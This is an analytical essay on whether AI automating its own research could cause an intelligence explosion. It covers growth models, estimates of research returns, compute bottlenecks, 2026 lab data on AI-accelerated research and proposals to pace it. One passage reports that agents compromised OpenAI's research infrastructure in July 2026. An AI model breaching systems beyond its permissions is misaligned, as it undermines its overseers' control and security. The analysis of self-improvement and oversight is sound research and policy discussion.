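Formal mathematics gives a model millions of problems and a reliable way to grade its answers. Developers also train models this way on other mathematics and programming problems, where the models learn from attempts that pass a check. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that whether a lack of data will limit AI progress depends mainly on how widely this approach generalises. They think it suits AI research, where an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. In biology, the feedback is slower and noisier.

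The timing of recent progress is consistent with some transfer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. AI systems also improved at skills closer to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing results, and had saturated it fifteen months later.

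None of this isolates the effect of training on formal proofs, because the same models were also trained directly on programming. A better test would be to train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on proofs and one on programming problems, and then give both the same research tasks.

There is also evidence that mathematical skill doesn't carry over completely to AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI published its account of these failures in September 2026, within weeks of lowering the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25. The two results may come from different models, but they suggest that a laboratory can be far ahead of human experts in mathematics while its systems still need human help with research. Lean identifies the step where a proof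 fails, whereas somebody debugging a training run first has to work out what to check.

### When one improvement pays for the next

A faster algorithm helps AI development more if the resulting AI then finds more algorithms. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much better an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He discussed evidence ranging from human evolution to chess programs, and proposed that people on each side of the debate write down the return curves they believed in, so that historical data could rule some of them out.

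niplav's *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* later simulated how such a process might go. It represented the space of algorithms as a grid and gave each point a value for its intelligence. The simulated AI searched the points around it by brute force and moved to the best one, and a more intelligent AI could search a larger area. In 9 of 14 runs, its intelligence jumped suddenly after the first step. But the values came from a method for drawing artificial landscapes, which makes neighbouring points similar, whereas changing one bit of a program can ruin it. niplav acknowledged in the post that a real AI might prove that whole regions contain nothing better and skip them. niplav later wrote that they no longer endorsed the post much.

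Economists have a simpler model of research, which several groups have applied to AI. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. The ratio

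r = λ/β

is called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. With r = 1.39, doubling the effort makes software 2.6 times as good, which more than pays for the next doubling of effort. With r = 0.83, it makes software only 1.8 times as good, and progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues work through the first case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages over three areas of AI. They assume, based on recent data on training efficiency, that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. For a case below 1, the table uses an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, with β set to 1, so each doubling takes 12.5% longer than the last.

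| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.1 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.2 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 11.5 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 41 months | 68 months |

After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start in the first case, and about a third as fast in the last. AI still makes useful discoveries when r is below 1, but progress slows unless people supply more chips or other resources.

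The first column can't continue forever, because it implies infinitely many doublings in about 19 months, and so infinite software quality. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down there, since r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have tested models like this on growth of a few percent a year, so even the early rows are a long extrapolation.

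In the model, a single faster subroutine that raises efficiency by 1% adds about two days of progress when software quality doubles every 4.5 months. With r = 1.39, it raises the growth rate by only about 0.4%. An intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates until years of advances take months or less, would need a steady supply of such gains.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For example, image recognition programs needed only 1/18 as much computing power to run in 2017 as in 2012, so their efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers had doubled every 20 months, r would be 20/15, or about 1.3. After looking at several areas of AI and computer science,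 they conclude that software probably improves faster than research effort grows.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for Epoch AI using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Tadepalli compares these with an earlier estimate by Davidson and Houlden, one by Erdil and colleagues, and a new one.

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
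|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges run from below 1 to above it. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which came largely from computer vision. Including other fields would probably make research effort appear to grow more slowly, and so raise r. Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. All the data on language models come from a period when computing power grew quickly, and some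 of the progress that researchers credit to software may have depended on that growth.

Tadepalli objects to the model itself, because it treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. By this logic, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion requires both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

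For efficiency, r is the growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks divided by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so taking logarithms gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Capability depends on how quickly AI becomes able to complete longer tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, about 60% of the research work that still needs people is automated, which gives returns of 3.45.

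Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs, and 49% of them led to an intelligence explosion. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the combinations, which is a firmer result. The search for faster algorithms is therefore more important than its small gains so far suggest, especially the search for faster ways to run models, because these determine how many automated researchers a laboratory can run. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

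### Is computing power for experiments the bottleneck?

Automated researchers would need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, but they see ways around the problem. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If an experiment takes 100 chips for a day and training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run two experiments in the same time.

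This works only if the experiments stay the same size. Suppose an idea has to be tested on a model nearly as large as the best current one. When algorithms improve, developers use the gain to train a more capable model, so a realistic experiment becomes more demanding by the same factor and the laboratory can run no more experiments than before.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data from AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate on a fixed number of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing without extra chips. The same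 data therefore support either conclusion, depending on an assumption about how large experiments have to be.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending and labour for one third. In a standard economic formula with these weights, 1,000 times as many researchers on the same chips would increase research only tenfold, because 1,000^(1/3) is 10. The one-third weight on labour divides r by three, which lowers their estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. On this assumption, none of their estimates implies an explosion.

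They also doubt that research can speed up without limit even when chips are plentiful, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Even infinitely many researchers as good as Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to improve the evidence, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its difficulty learning continuously on the job.

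The dispute therefore depends largely on how much small experiments reveal about large models. Muon's spread from the nanoGPT speedrun to much larger models supports Forethought's side. But a few successes don't show how many good ideas for large models a laboratory would miss if it tested only small ones.

Chan and colleagues list algorithmic progress that needs no experiments as one way around a shortage of computing power. Theorem proving has an advantage here because a proof that two kernels are equivalent requires no training run. Searching for the proof takes some computing power, but far less than training a frontier model. So if experiments become the bottleneck, proved subroutines will make up a larger share of the progress that remains possible. That progress would be slow, since better learning methods have produced much larger gains and usually need experiments.

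### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Laboratories began to publish detailed figures on their use of AI in research in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power than before.

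According to the same report, however, agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

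Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader noted that if researchers spend half their time coding and the other half can't be shortened, even instant coding can at most double their output, as Amdahl's law implies.

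METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more direct evidence because it measures how quickly the models improved. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

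METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Another reason for caution is that progress on Epoch AI's index also almost doubled in April 2024, when AI could do little research by itself, so a new training method can have a similar effect.

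Even so, given the assessment, laboratories may well be improving faster than public contests indicate. In August, seven public measures of algorithmic progress had shown no clear acceleration. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is only weak evidence in the dispute about experiments, because Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period, while the theory of a software-driven explosion assumes that computing power stays fixed.

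If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that better software and more training compute each contributed one unit of progress a year before AI assistance. To double the total from two units to four with the same growth in compute, software has to contribute three. If software progress depends equally on labour and on experiments, tripling it with the same experiments requires nine times as much labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones faster, so Cotra suggests a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

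Others disagree about this conversion from productivity to progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, compared with the fourfold gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a speed-up of about five times would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. If progress grows as a fixed power of labour, making researchers ten times as fast speeds up progress 2.7 times on Redwood's figure but only 1.5 times on Anthropic's. The difference reflects the same uncertainty about how far thinking can replace experiments.

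None of these figures measures how much theorem proving contributed. They mostly describe writing code, running experiments and fixing problems, which suggests that general research assistance currently matters more than proofs about algorithms.

### How laboratories propose to pace it

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra summarises it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those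 models had crossed the early warning threshold at the time.

OpenAI wants governments to require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In their paper, Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, ask policymakers to consider measures such as limits on how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, and tools to verify that companies comply. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow down every company except a favoured one.

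OpenAI's experience shows that restricting one model can do little to reduce the total amount of training research. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because of possible dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

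Faster algorithms also weaken limits on computing power, because they let developers do more with the same chips. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make rules based on computing power outdated. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and a limit stays fixed for a year, a developer could end the year by training a model that would have needed about six times as many chips at the start.
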